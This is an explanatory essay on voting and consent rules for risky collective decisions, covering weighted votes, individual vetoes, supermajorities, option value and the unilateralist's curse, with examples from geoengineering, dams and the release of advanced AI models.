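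| C | 1 | A and C |

Town A holds a veto, and Towns B and C can each win only with A's support. B therefore has no more power than C, despite its 48 extra votes. If each town votes by coin flip, A's vote decides the result three quarters of the time, and B's and C's votes each decide it a quarter of the time.

A voter can have votes but no power. Gelman and colleagues give the example of four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes under majority rule. Any two of the three larger voters can form a majority, so the voter with 2 votes never affects the outcome, and the voter with 12 has no more power than the voter with 6.

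These oddities mostly disappear in large electorates where no voter dominates, because power under the coin-flip model is then roughly proportional to weight. They matter more in small bodies, such as a commission of a few states. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are not worried, because their argument about good results depends on weights, not power. If B and C both oppose A, the vote is 50 to 50 and the stakes on the two sides are equal, so leaving things as they are is reasonable. But Angell and Huseby want weighted votes to give people more control over what affects them most, and Town B has no more control than Town C even though it has 49 times as much at stake.

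### Nozick's suitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick uses several examples to challenge the idea that being affected by a decision earns someone a vote on it. A woman's four suitors get no vote on whom she marries. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini considered retiring, his orchestra's musicians stood to lose good jobs, but that gave them no say in whether he did. If someone lends a bus to a group for a year, the group cannot demand a vote on whether to give it back, however much its members have come to rely on it.

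Nozick concludes that people have no right to a say in decisions that someone else has a right to make. Other decisions, such as a decision to kill someone, violate people's rights and are wrong whether or not anyone votes on them. He doubts that this leaves much for a right to a say to cover.

Fung replies by limiting the all-affected principle to organisations and asking only for influence, which need not mean a vote. This answers Nozick's example of the suitors and probably the one about Toscanini, but it doesn't settle the underlying disagreement. If a company wants to close a factory, Nozick would ask whether the owners have the right to close it, while Fung would give the workers some influence even if the owners have that right.

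The suitors may be a bigger problem for Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who apply their principle to any decision, including whether to scratch one's nose. They explain personal freedom by saying that some choices affect only the person who makes them. But the suitors have a stake in whom the woman marries, so the principle would presumably give them a little power over her choice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that her stake is far larger than theirs, but most people would say the suitors should get no power even if it weren't.

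Imposing a risk does not fit neatly into either of Nozick's categories. Exposing a town to a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is not quite the same as killing its residents, but it is not much like taking back a bus either. If imposing the risk violates the residents' rights, giving them a vote is not enough, because a majority vote can't make it acceptable to kill the minority. Each resident would then have a claim to something closer to an individual right to refuse.

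### Permanent minorities

People accept losing a vote more easily when they expect to win some later ones. Someone whose side wins half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing ten votes in a row. A permanent minority, such as a small ethnic group whose neighbours always vote the other way, loses all ten.

If sixty people always outvote the same forty, no single vote ever decides the outcome. Measured by the chance of casting a deciding vote, all 100 people are equally powerless, yet the sixty always get what they want, so this measure can't explain what is wrong. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that the usual defence of majority rule overlooks this power of numbers, and concludes that majority rule can conflict with political equality and that institutions which limit majorities, such as federalism, need not be undemocratic.

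Goodin is less worried about including too many voters. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people and a million unaffected people also vote. Goodin expects the million to vote more or less at random and cancel out, leaving the result to the 1,000. But even if the million flip coins, their votes rarely cancel exactly, and the 1,000 lose about one time in six. If each of the million has a 50.1% chance of voting against them, they lose about five times in six. A slight prejudice or a slightly lower electricity bill could easily shift opinion by that much.

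Weighting would protect these 1,000 people if their combined stakes were larger than everyone else's. It would not protect the ten people in the earlier example who lost eight units each while ninety others gained one each, because their combined stake was 80 against 90. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention another protection, vote trading, in which a minority supports other groups on issues it cares less about in return for their support. That works only while the other groups need the minority's votes, and a solid majority doesn't need them. A permanent minority facing a grave danger would need a protection that does not depend on outnumbering anyone or finding allies, such as an individual right to refuse, or at least a voting threshold high enough above one half that the minority could block a proposal with its own votes.

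## Does each person exposed to a grave risk hold a veto?

In medicine, a competent patient who understands an operation can decline it, and the surgeon must accept that even if the patient will probably die without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives a single non-expert a veto over some treatments, even against many expert physicians. The wisdom of crowds, often used to defend democracy, can't justify this veto, because one patient isn't a crowd and may well be wrong about the operation. The veto has to rest on something else, such as the fact that the body at risk is the patient's own.

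Political consent is much looser than medical consent. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) notes that patients must know their options and something about what each involves. When people say a country "chose" a policy, some voters chose it and others chose a competing one, and voters rarely decide on a single policy by itself.

### The taxi at the bridge

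The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies the medical intuition to technology in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a family of three in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four of them. The family would of course say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thought the release might endanger. No catastrophe followed the release, but that doesn't show it was right to go ahead without asking, just as a safe landing wouldn't vindicate a driver who jumped without asking.

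Suppose two of the passengers want to jump and the third refuses. The driver should still wait, so the example supports giving each passenger a veto and not just a vote. But this veto is easy to accept because waiting takes only five minutes and the driver could let the nervous passenger out before jumping. With a risk to the whole world, the wait may be longer and people who refuse may have no way to leave.

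### Why medical consent is hard to extend

Häggström concludes that medical consent doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies. He draws on a 2006 article by Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, who opposed attempts to bring informed consent into engineering and land-use planning.

Hansson's first objection is that the people whose consent is needed can't all be identified. A surgeon knows who the patient is, but a company building a dam can't name everyone a failure might hurt, such as a family that moves to the valley ten years later. Giving everyone on the list a veto would stop almost every large project, but without a veto, Hansson thinks the process shouldn't be called "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". His most important objection is that consent concerns a finished proposal. People who can only accept or refuse a dam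 can't help work out whether a smaller dam, or none, would meet the same need.

A veto would also block everyday activities. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if every imposed risk required actual consent, anyone could stop a neighbour from driving or from heating a house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

Unanimous agreement becomes very unlikely in large groups, even when almost everyone would agree. Suppose a project endangers 100,000 people, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing. The chance that they all agree is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%. With the same refusal rate, three passengers in a taxi would all agree 99.97% of the time. If 8 billion people each had a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance of unanimity would be only about 0.03%.

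Real refusals aren't independent, which can make unanimity much more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that safety tests go well and cut the refusal rate to one in a million, and that otherwise the rate is about 2 in 10,000. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that all 100,000 people agree rises to about 45%. However well the tests go, a very large population will still include people who refuse on principle or by mistake.

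Vetoes can also block every option at once. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only qualified repairman could fix it but would have a 90% chance of dying. The managers could instead release the gas, exposing 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. On average, the repair would kill 0.9 people and the release would kill ten. Hansson uses the case to argue that a rational person might still refuse to sacrifice the repairman. If everyone involved has a veto, the repairman can forbid the repair and any neighbour can forbid the release, leaving the managers unable to do either.

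Hansson thinks everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. A larger benefit to someone else isn't enough. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for a pedestrian. Hansson proposes that a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. The pedestrian puts up with other people's cars and may drive in return.

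This gives people a claim to fair treatment but not a veto, because someone else may judge whether the system is fair. It also applies less easily to catastrophic risk than to traffic, because most people can't expose an AI company to a comparable danger in return. The company would therefore have to show that these people get a fair share of the benefits.

### Three meanings of consent

Perhaps people can consent without being asked individually. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2016) examines explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to deliberate changes in the climate. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult affected people and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

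A patient gives explicit consent. Someone who knows the danger and freely accepts it has much less reason to complain about being exposed. But nobody can ask future generations, who will live with the altered climate, for their consent. Wong also doubts that people can be properly informed when scientists themselves are deeply uncertain, or that their agreement is voluntary when they couldn't escape the effects by refusing.

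Implied consent is inferred from behaviour. If people accept one technology, an official might reason that they also accept another with a similar level of risk. This inference might justify a familiar risk with well-known odds. But it requires an objective measure of risk, and there isn't a good one for an intervention whose probabilities are unknown. The official must also assume that people's values stay the same over time and between settings. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay hasn't agreed to an equal danger from a stranger's experiment. Wong warns that implied consent lets experts decide for everyone else and call it the public's choice.

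Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, for example if they were fully rational and bargaining fairly. It is most useful for justifying general rules and institutions. But the fact that people would agree to something doesn't mean they have, and if fair conditions justify the decision, the imaginary agreement may add nothing. Hansson adds that people handle risk by different rules, so even imaginary bargainers might never agree.

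Only explicit consent gives anyone a veto. Wong argues that requiring it for geoengineering assumes a particular ideal of democracy, in which everyone affected takes part directly. Someone who prefers representative democracy might require only that people would accept the institutions that decide. But Wong is mainly discussing what makes a decision politically legitimate, and treats the justification owed to a person put at risk as a separate question. For example, a properly elected parliament could still wrong a patient by ordering an operation the patient had refused.

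### Losing the right to refuse

Even a real right to refuse might have exceptions. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that a refusal of solar geoengineering can be overridden if it comes from the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. The proposal is appealing because a country that caused much of the warming, and won't cut its emissions, is in a poor position to forbid geoengineering that others need.

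The exception covers only some refusals. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that has emitted very little, wants a ban or non-use agreement on planetary-scale solar geoengineering. Its representative called the technology "an unacceptable risk that we cannot afford to take", according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *UN-Science Summit*. African environment ministers have also called for a non-use agreement, Gupta reports in *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. Both accounts come from a campaign against the technology, but the governments do hold these positions, and their countries aren't the primary contributors. If these countries hold vetoes, overriding the largest emitters' refusals won't be enough to get the project approved.

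The argument is also hard to extend from states to individuals. A large emitter's population includes babies and people too poor to own a car, and their government's record is a weak reason to cancel their right to refuse. Even a heavy polluter may owe money or deep emission cuts without having to accept the risk of disaster. The argument is strongest when the dangerous remedy is the only one left and the people refusing it are the reason nothing safer is available.

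*Earned Consent* gives even less support to an AI company that promises to cure disease. The people refusing the risk mostly didn't cause the diseases, so they haven't lost their right to refuse in the way the paper describes.

### Who suffers if nothing happens

A veto preserves the status quo, but people die in the status quo too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

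Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have 1,400 years, roughly the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

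Averages also hide conflicts between people. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk of death below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%. At a risk of 50%, life expectancy alone gives the older person a reason to want the launch and the younger one a reason to veto it.

The calculation leaves out much of what people care about. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would reject such a gamble and that he cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's model excludes. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one defence was that the paper's focus on people alive today is one component of a more plausible view.

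Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The omission matters, since a surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. But a veto over superintelligence is harder to justify than a veto over surgery. A patient who refuses an operation risks only their own life, while someone who vetoes superintelligence also decides for dying strangers who want to take the chance.

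Defenders of the veto can answer that nobody is imposing the disease on the stranger, and most people think that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue someone else. That seems a good reason to give the refuser's claim more weight, though probably not unlimited weight when millions of people need the rescue. The answer is much weaker when people also cause the harm that the risky action is meant to prevent. With climate change, those who would suffer from continued warming can say that emissions are being imposed on them without their consent, so neither using geoengineering nor refusing it leaves everyone free of imposed risk.

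A veto might do less harm if it only delayed a project until the evidence improved. When Bostrom adds safety research to the model, the best delay is often a few years. But if each person held a veto, the project couldn't go ahead until the last person was convinced, which might never happen.

### Holding out for money

A veto can also be worth money. Suppose a company would earn 800 units from a factory that harms 100 residents. Half of them would lose one unit each and the other half nine each, for a total loss of 500. The company could compensate everyone and still have 300 left.

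If the project's developer has paid the other 99 residents exactly what they lose, it has at least 301 units left, and the last resident can demand almost all 301 despite losing only one. Since the last person to sign gets the best deal, everyone has a reason to wait, and the project may collapse even though all of them could have gained from it.

Bargaining can fail even if nobody waits. If the company can't tell who would lose nine units, everyone can claim that loss. The company then has to offer all 100 people nine units each, 900 in total, and it gives up. In economists' models, the chance of reaching a worthwhile deal falls towards zero as the number of people who have a veto, and who alone know how much they would lose, grows.

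A high price for consent isn't always extortion, because the residents would bear the danger and it isn't obvious that the company should keep all of the gain. Someone who refuses any sum because they don't want to die can also look, from the outside, like someone holding out for a better offer. A law against selling consent would remove the financial motive for holding out, but it would also stop honest deals with people who would happily accept the risk for fair pay. And people could still use their vetoes to bargain for something else, such as a new road.

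### A veto over grave risks only

One way to avoid a society of stalemates is to keep the veto for dangers that are both grave and new, so that it would not apply to driving or heating. Steigleder similarly argues in *Risk and Rights* that a right against every imposed risk would drastically restrict freedom, but that a rights-based ethics can't treat imposing risks as generally harmless. The task is then to find criteria for which risks people have a right to refuse.

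Hansson doubts that rights alone can set a probability below which a risk violates no one's rights. He cites Nozick's observation that, in the traditional view, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size of harm, there is no obvious way to set a minimum probability. A society can still choose a number, as it does for speed limits, but it has to justify that number on grounds other than rights.

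A veto rule must also specify whether to measure the risk to each person or to everyone together. A one in a million chance of death may look too small to justify a personal veto. But if the same event would kill all 8 billion people, Häggström calculates an expected death toll of 8,000, which makes the risk a disaster when judged as a whole.

Small risks add up as well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A limit on grave risks therefore has to cover a whole programme, or developers could stay under it by splitting the risk across many small steps.

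Limiting the veto to new risks makes the status-quo problem worse, because people could block a new kind of power station while an old one that kills more people kept running. Even this narrower veto would effectively ban grave new risks if all 8 billion people held it, and the important decision would pass to whoever classifies a risk as grave. Some people would welcome a ban on risking extinction, but they could argue for it directly, without claiming that it expresses everyone's consent.

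Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2015), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, propose majority rule with veto power instead of unanimity for groups that want to make only changes that harm nobody. Members can vote against a proposal because they doubt it will work, and save the veto for proposals that would harm them. A unanimity rule treats these two objections alike. The proposed rule suits a committee better than the world's population, because one person can still stop everything and very few large projects harm nobody.

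### Giving the veto to groups

Another answer is to give the veto to a group, as some countries do for towns asked to host nuclear waste. That leaves far fewer people to persuade, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. If each of 200 governments independently had a 10% chance of refusing a global project, the chance that all would accept it would be about 1 in 1.4 billion. Each government could also hold out for payment, as the residents did.

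A single group chosen to represent everyone would avoid this. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" to replace website consent notices. Randomly selected people would hear from companies, regulators and campaigners, discuss a use of personal data, and accept it, set conditions or refuse it on behalf of the population. This deals with one of Hansson's objections, because members could negotiate the terms instead of only accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. It might also produce better-informed decisions than asking everyone. The paper cites research on similar assemblies in which three quarters of the proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members.

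The proposal is an untested design exercise about data. An assembly can meet again the next year to correct a mistake about advertising, but a mistake about a pathogen may be impossible to correct. Random selection also leaves out most of the people who would refuse. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has an illness that makes a project especially dangerous for them. A random assembly of 100 has a 99% chance of including none of them. Kyi and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest selecting members by relevant characteristics or letting vulnerable groups make separate decisions. Each separate decision brings back some of the difficulty of getting everyone to agree.

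Asking only a sample of people can still stop a project. Lawford-Smith argues that large representative samples could in principle give global democratic authority for solar geoengineering, but the results of an Australian experiment suggested that people would refuse. Lawford-Smith concludes that if this is true elsewhere, no single actor may deploy it. Results from one country are weak evidence about the rest of the world.

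Consent is harder to interpret when it comes from a group. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, notes that public health measures usually apply to whole groups whose members can't opt out, and that some members typically consent while others don't. Similarly, a town can vote to accept a waste store even if some of the people who will live near it don't consent.

Häggström concedes in his reply to Bostrom that requiring literally everyone's consent to superintelligence would amount to a ban, which even he finds a bit much. He asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population", which is far more than any AI company has sought. But in the taxi example, a majority rule would let two passengers approve the jump even if the third, who is still in the car, did not consent.

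## Should an irreversible decision need more than a simple majority?

Decisions that are hard to undo, such as changing a constitution, often require a supermajority, which is more votes than a simple majority. If at least 80 of 100 voters must approve a project, any 21 of them can block it, even if the other 79 want it. Under simple majority rule, those 21 would need 29 allies to block it. Anyone who proposes a supermajority therefore has to explain why approving a project should take more votes than blocking it.

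### The case for one half

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states them formally. In plain words:

- The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- It makes no difference who casts which vote.
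- The rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Gaining votes never hurts an option, and if the vote is tied, one person changing sides is enough to break the tie.

Weighted votes violate the second condition. A supermajority requirement violates the third, neutrality. With an 80% threshold, one "no" vote cancels out four "yes" votes.

May's theorem doesn't prove that a rule ought to be neutral. Criminal courts aren't neutral between convicting and acquitting, and few people want them to be, because most people think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

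The Rae-Taylor theorem is another argument for a threshold of one half. If each person is equally likely to end up on either side, and being outvoted is equally bad on both, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting what they want. Supporters of a higher bar for dangerous projects reject the assumption of equal losses, because they think people who have an unwanted danger imposed on them usually lose more than people who go without a project they wanted.

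### The costs of being outvoted and of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. The more people who have to agree, the less harm this person can expect from decisions that go against them, and they can expect none if everyone must agree. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort as the required number rises.

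The second cost rises especially fast near unanimity, because people can gain by holding out, as they can with individual vetoes. If a project needs only 60 of 100 people, its supporters can turn to someone else when one person makes outrageous demands. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as curves without formulas, but a made-up example shows how the best threshold rises with the damage a decision could do. Let *u* be the share of people the rule allows to be outvoted, which is 20% if a decision needs 80%. Suppose the expected harm from being outvoted is *S* × *u*, where *S* measures the potential damage, and the cost of reaching agreement is 1/*u*. The total is smallest when *u* = 1/√*S*, so the best threshold is 50% if *S* is 4, 80% if *S* is 25, and 90% if *S* is 100.

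A society should use different thresholds for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock would accept a fairly low threshold for ordinary public services, but something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property or basic rights. Their example is American zoning boards, which may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbours before letting an owner use land in a new way.

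Buchanan and Tullock's argument relies on people not knowing which side of a decision they will be on. Someone who lives below a proposed dam does know, and will want approval to require a larger majority than the company planning to build it would want. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, predictable divisions in which one side already has the advantage.

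### A threshold from unequal errors

The size of the two possible mistakes gives a more exact threshold. Suppose people are voting on whether to take a project one step further. Each person who thinks it has already gone far enough will lose *a* units if it goes further, and each person who wants more will lose *b* units if it doesn't. If a share *s* of voters want more, going further saves them *s* × *b* and costs the others (1 − *s*) × *a*. It reduces the total loss only if:

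*s* × *b* > (1 − *s*) × *a*, which means *s* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If going too far is as bad as not going far enough, the threshold is one half. If going too far is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. With 79 people in favour of going further and 21 against, going further would prevent 79 units of harm and cause 84 (21 × 4). With 81 in favour and 19 against, it would prevent 81 and cause 76.

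This gives the same result as weighted voting without measuring each person's stake, as long as everyone on the same side has the same amount to lose. It also has the same weakness. In the earlier example, where ninety people gain one unit each and ten lose eight each, the threshold is 8/9, or about 89%, so the project passes with 90% of the vote.

The economist Martin Weitzman derived the same threshold for solar geoengineering in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). He started from its low cost, perhaps $8 billion a year, which one worried country could pay alone. Because other countries would find it hard to reverse the effect, the country that wants the most cooling would set the level for everyone.

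Weitzman proposed a world assembly with votes in proportion to population. It would need three quarters of the votes to increase geoengineering but only one quarter to reduce it. He chose three quarters by assuming, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much geoengineering is three times as bad as too little, and suggested that a more cautious person might choose four fifths.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 units of cooling. Each country loses three points for every unit above what it wants and one point for every unit below. If any country can act alone, the one that wants 10 units imposes them, and the total loss is 99 points. A simple majority would settle on 2 units, for a loss of 19 points, and the three-quarters rule would settle on 1 unit, for a loss of 16. In this example, having a simple majority vote reduces the loss by 80 points, and the higher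 threshold reduces it by only 3 more.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Weitzman assumes that everyone has one preferred level of geoengineering, and that their losses rise in a straight line on either side of it. He assumes the slopes are the same for everyone, so each extra unit harms a country that would lose its monsoon no more than one that would have slightly duller summers. He also assumes that geoengineering costs almost nothing, and that countries agree to join the assembly and obey it. He calls his proposal almost surely naive, and says he has no good answer to why countries would join.

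His rule also assumes that the assembly can reverse its decisions. Much of its protection comes from allowing a quarter of the voters to reduce geoengineering, so that they can undo a mistake. A low threshold for stopping offers no such protection when a decision can't be reversed. For example, once a company has published an AI model for anyone to download, no vote can get every copy back.

### When everyone loses together

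The formula treats a "no" vote as a sign that the voter will be harmed. That makes sense if some countries gain from a cooler climate and others lose, but less so if the danger is human extinction, because "yes" voters would die too. Voters then disagree mainly about how likely the disaster is, so their votes matter as evidence about the danger.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Such a group needs only a small supermajority, even when wrongly going ahead is much worse than wrongly refusing. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of 100 voters has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. Each "yes" vote beyond the number of "no" votes multiplies the odds that the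 project is safe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If wrongly going ahead is four times as bad as wrongly refusing, the project should be more than 80% likely to be safe, which means odds better than four to one. A lead of four votes, or 52 to 48, is enough. If wrongly going ahead is 1,000 times as bad, 59 votes are enough.

But people who read the same newspapers or trust the same experts don't make independent mistakes. If the 100 voters are ten groups of ten, each following one opinion leader, a lead of four requires seven of the ten leaders, or 70 votes. If going ahead wrongly is 1,000 times as bad, even all 100 votes aren't enough. This is a serious problem for decisions about a new technology, because predictions about it often rest on a few shared theories and data sets. A supermajority of poorly informed people may add little evidence, and a few independent safety studies might add much more.

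### The value of waiting

A council that votes not to flood a valley can vote again next year, but it cannot reverse the decision once the valley is flooded. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry showed that this difference gives waiting a value of its own, now called option value or quasi-option value.

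Suppose flooding the valley is equally likely to bring 100 units of benefit or 60 units of damage. Flooding it now is worth 20 units on average, half of 100 minus half of 60. If the council first waits a year for a survey that reveals which outcome to expect, it can flood the valley only in the good case, so waiting is worth 50 units on average. The difference, 30 units, is the option value. The council should therefore wait unless the losses from the delay exceed 30 units.

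This argument doesn't depend on the council being cautious. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple two-period version in which option value is never negative, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. But waiting helps only if it brings information. If the survey can't distinguish the two cases, a year's delay gains nothing, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. Some things can be learned only through small trials, and a council that forbids them may wait for years and learn little.

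Rejecting a proposal can also be irreversible. If a town rejects a flood barrier and a flood comes that winter, approving the barrier afterwards won't undo the damage. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Calling a decision irreversible is therefore little reason to require more than a simple majority until someone has compared what each choice would make impossible.

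Option value is a better argument for a delay than for a supermajority. A simple majority of voters who understood the example would vote to wait for the survey. If voters were too impatient to wait, an 80% rule might produce the same delay, but it would still require 80% after a favourable survey, when there was nothing left to wait for.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Voting thresholds don't help if someone can act without a vote. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country has decided for all of them.

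The unilateralist's curse arises in a model even though everyone wants what is best for the world and their estimates are right on average. If a project is harmful, the more people who could start it, the more likely it is that at least one of them will mistakenly think it is good.

In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, where there were almost none. One landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting and said they could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed farmland across large parts of the country.

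Bostrom and colleagues give each decision-maker's estimate of a project's value a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each decision-maker then has about a 16% chance of thinking the project is good if its true value is −1, and about an 84% chance if it is +1. The table applies this model to five countries under four rules.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
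|---|---|---|
| Any one country may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

With twenty countries each able to act alone, the chance that a harmful project goes ahead rises to 97%. As in Weitzman's model, the biggest improvement comes from replacing unilateral action with a majority vote. Requiring four votes of five instead of three stops a few more harmful projects but also blocks many more good ones. If good and harmful projects are equally common, requiring the fourth vote is worthwhile only if wrongly going ahead is more than about five times as bad as wrongly refusing. Also requiring the fifth would be worthwhile only if it were about 150 times as bad. The same trade-off would arise if several governments had to approve the use of powerful AI chips.

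Bostrom and colleagues describe the last row as the same curse in reverse, because when everyone has a veto the most pessimistic person decides. They suggest a majority vote among those able to act as one remedy, but note that if two of three capable actors favour a project, the vote approves it even when almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. The vote also leaves out people who never learned how to do the project because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would have this bias, since most people who thought the technology too dangerous to build didn't found one.

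*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to it presumably thought it should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may not support their principle, but reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped. The record is also a poor guide to catastrophic risks, because a society can survive many bad leaks and still benefit overall from the good ones, but no such benefits can make up for its extinction.

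### The case against supermajorities

In 2008, 52.3% of Californian voters voted to take away same-sex couples' right to marry. A supermajority requirement would have prevented this. But supermajority rules have also kept minorities from gaining rights. The filibuster, a tactic in the US Senate that now takes 60 of 100 votes to overcome, long helped Southern senators block civil rights laws. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt write that such rules protect the interests, "though arguably not the rights", of minorities in a legislature.

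The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg points out that supermajority rules first appeared as an alternative to unanimity. A two-thirds rule makes decisions harder to block than they are under unanimity, but easier to block than under majority rule. Her main objection is that it biases the result towards the status quo and gives some people's judgment more weight than others'.

The political scientist Douglas Rae observed in 1975 that some people always like the status quo more than others do, so a rule that favours the status quo favours those people. A defender of supermajority rules could answer that they still treat each voter identically, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* notes, but this formal equality does not remove the advantage.

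Anthony McGann, another political scientist, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than a supermajority rule does. Suppose three towns have 3, 3 and 2 votes. If a proposal needs five votes, any two towns can pass it, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. If it needs six, the two larger towns can pass it together but neither can pass it with the smallest, so the smallest has no power. If it needs seven, every town has a veto, but a town that is suffering under the status quo needs both of the others to agree before it can change anything.

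McGann also argues more generally that losing under majority rule is rarely permanent. An outvoted group can form a new majority by offering some members of the old one a better deal, and a majority that knows this has a reason to treat the losers decently. The larger the majority required, the more bad outcomes a group can't overturn. This is a good argument about taxes or school funding, but a weak one about irreversible decisions such as flooding a valley, because the losers can't undo them even if they win the next election.

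His warning about the status quo is harder to answer. A supermajority requirement usually protects the existing law, and a law's effects can change completely while its wording stays the same. Suppose the law lets companies release any AI model they like, and changing it takes an 80% vote. As the models become more dangerous, a minority of 21% can keep the releases going and block any protection for the people exposed to them. A supermajority requirement protects people from a dangerous step only if it applies to taking that step, whether a government or a company takes it.

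### Delays, second votes and a narrower bar

A society could try to get the benefits of a supermajority without giving a minority so much power by requiring a delay between a proposal and the vote. This fits the logic of option value well, since it gives a safety study time to finish. The delay can also have a fixed end, unlike a minority's power to block. But a delay doesn't help people when everyone already knows they will be harmed. If sixty people want a waste store and forty will have to live beside it, the vote can still be 60 to 40 after a year's wait.

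Two simple majority votes can work better than one supermajority vote when the dispute is about facts. In the model with five countries, a single vote requiring three of five passes 3% of harmful projects and 97% of good ones. If the countries make completely new estimates and vote again, only 0.1% of harmful projects pass both votes, while 94% of good ones do. Two votes therefore block more harmful projects and pass more good ones than the four-of-five rule, because the second vote uses new information. If the countries repeat their old estimates, the second vote changes nothing. The period between the votes has to include new tests, preferably by people who had no part in the first ones.

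Another possibility is to require a supermajority only for the irreversible step. A simple majority could approve research, small trials or a pause, but flooding the valley or releasing the model would need 80%. This would answer much of Schwartzberg's and McGann's objection, because a minority could no longer block ordinary policy. A simple majority could also stop a project at any time before the final step.

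Someone would still have to decide which step is irreversible, and there may not be an obvious one. A town that has spent ten years and most of its budget preparing for a waste store may find it almost impossible to refuse the waste, even though each earlier decision looked reversible. Supporters of a project would also have a reason to describe its riskiest stage as just another trial.

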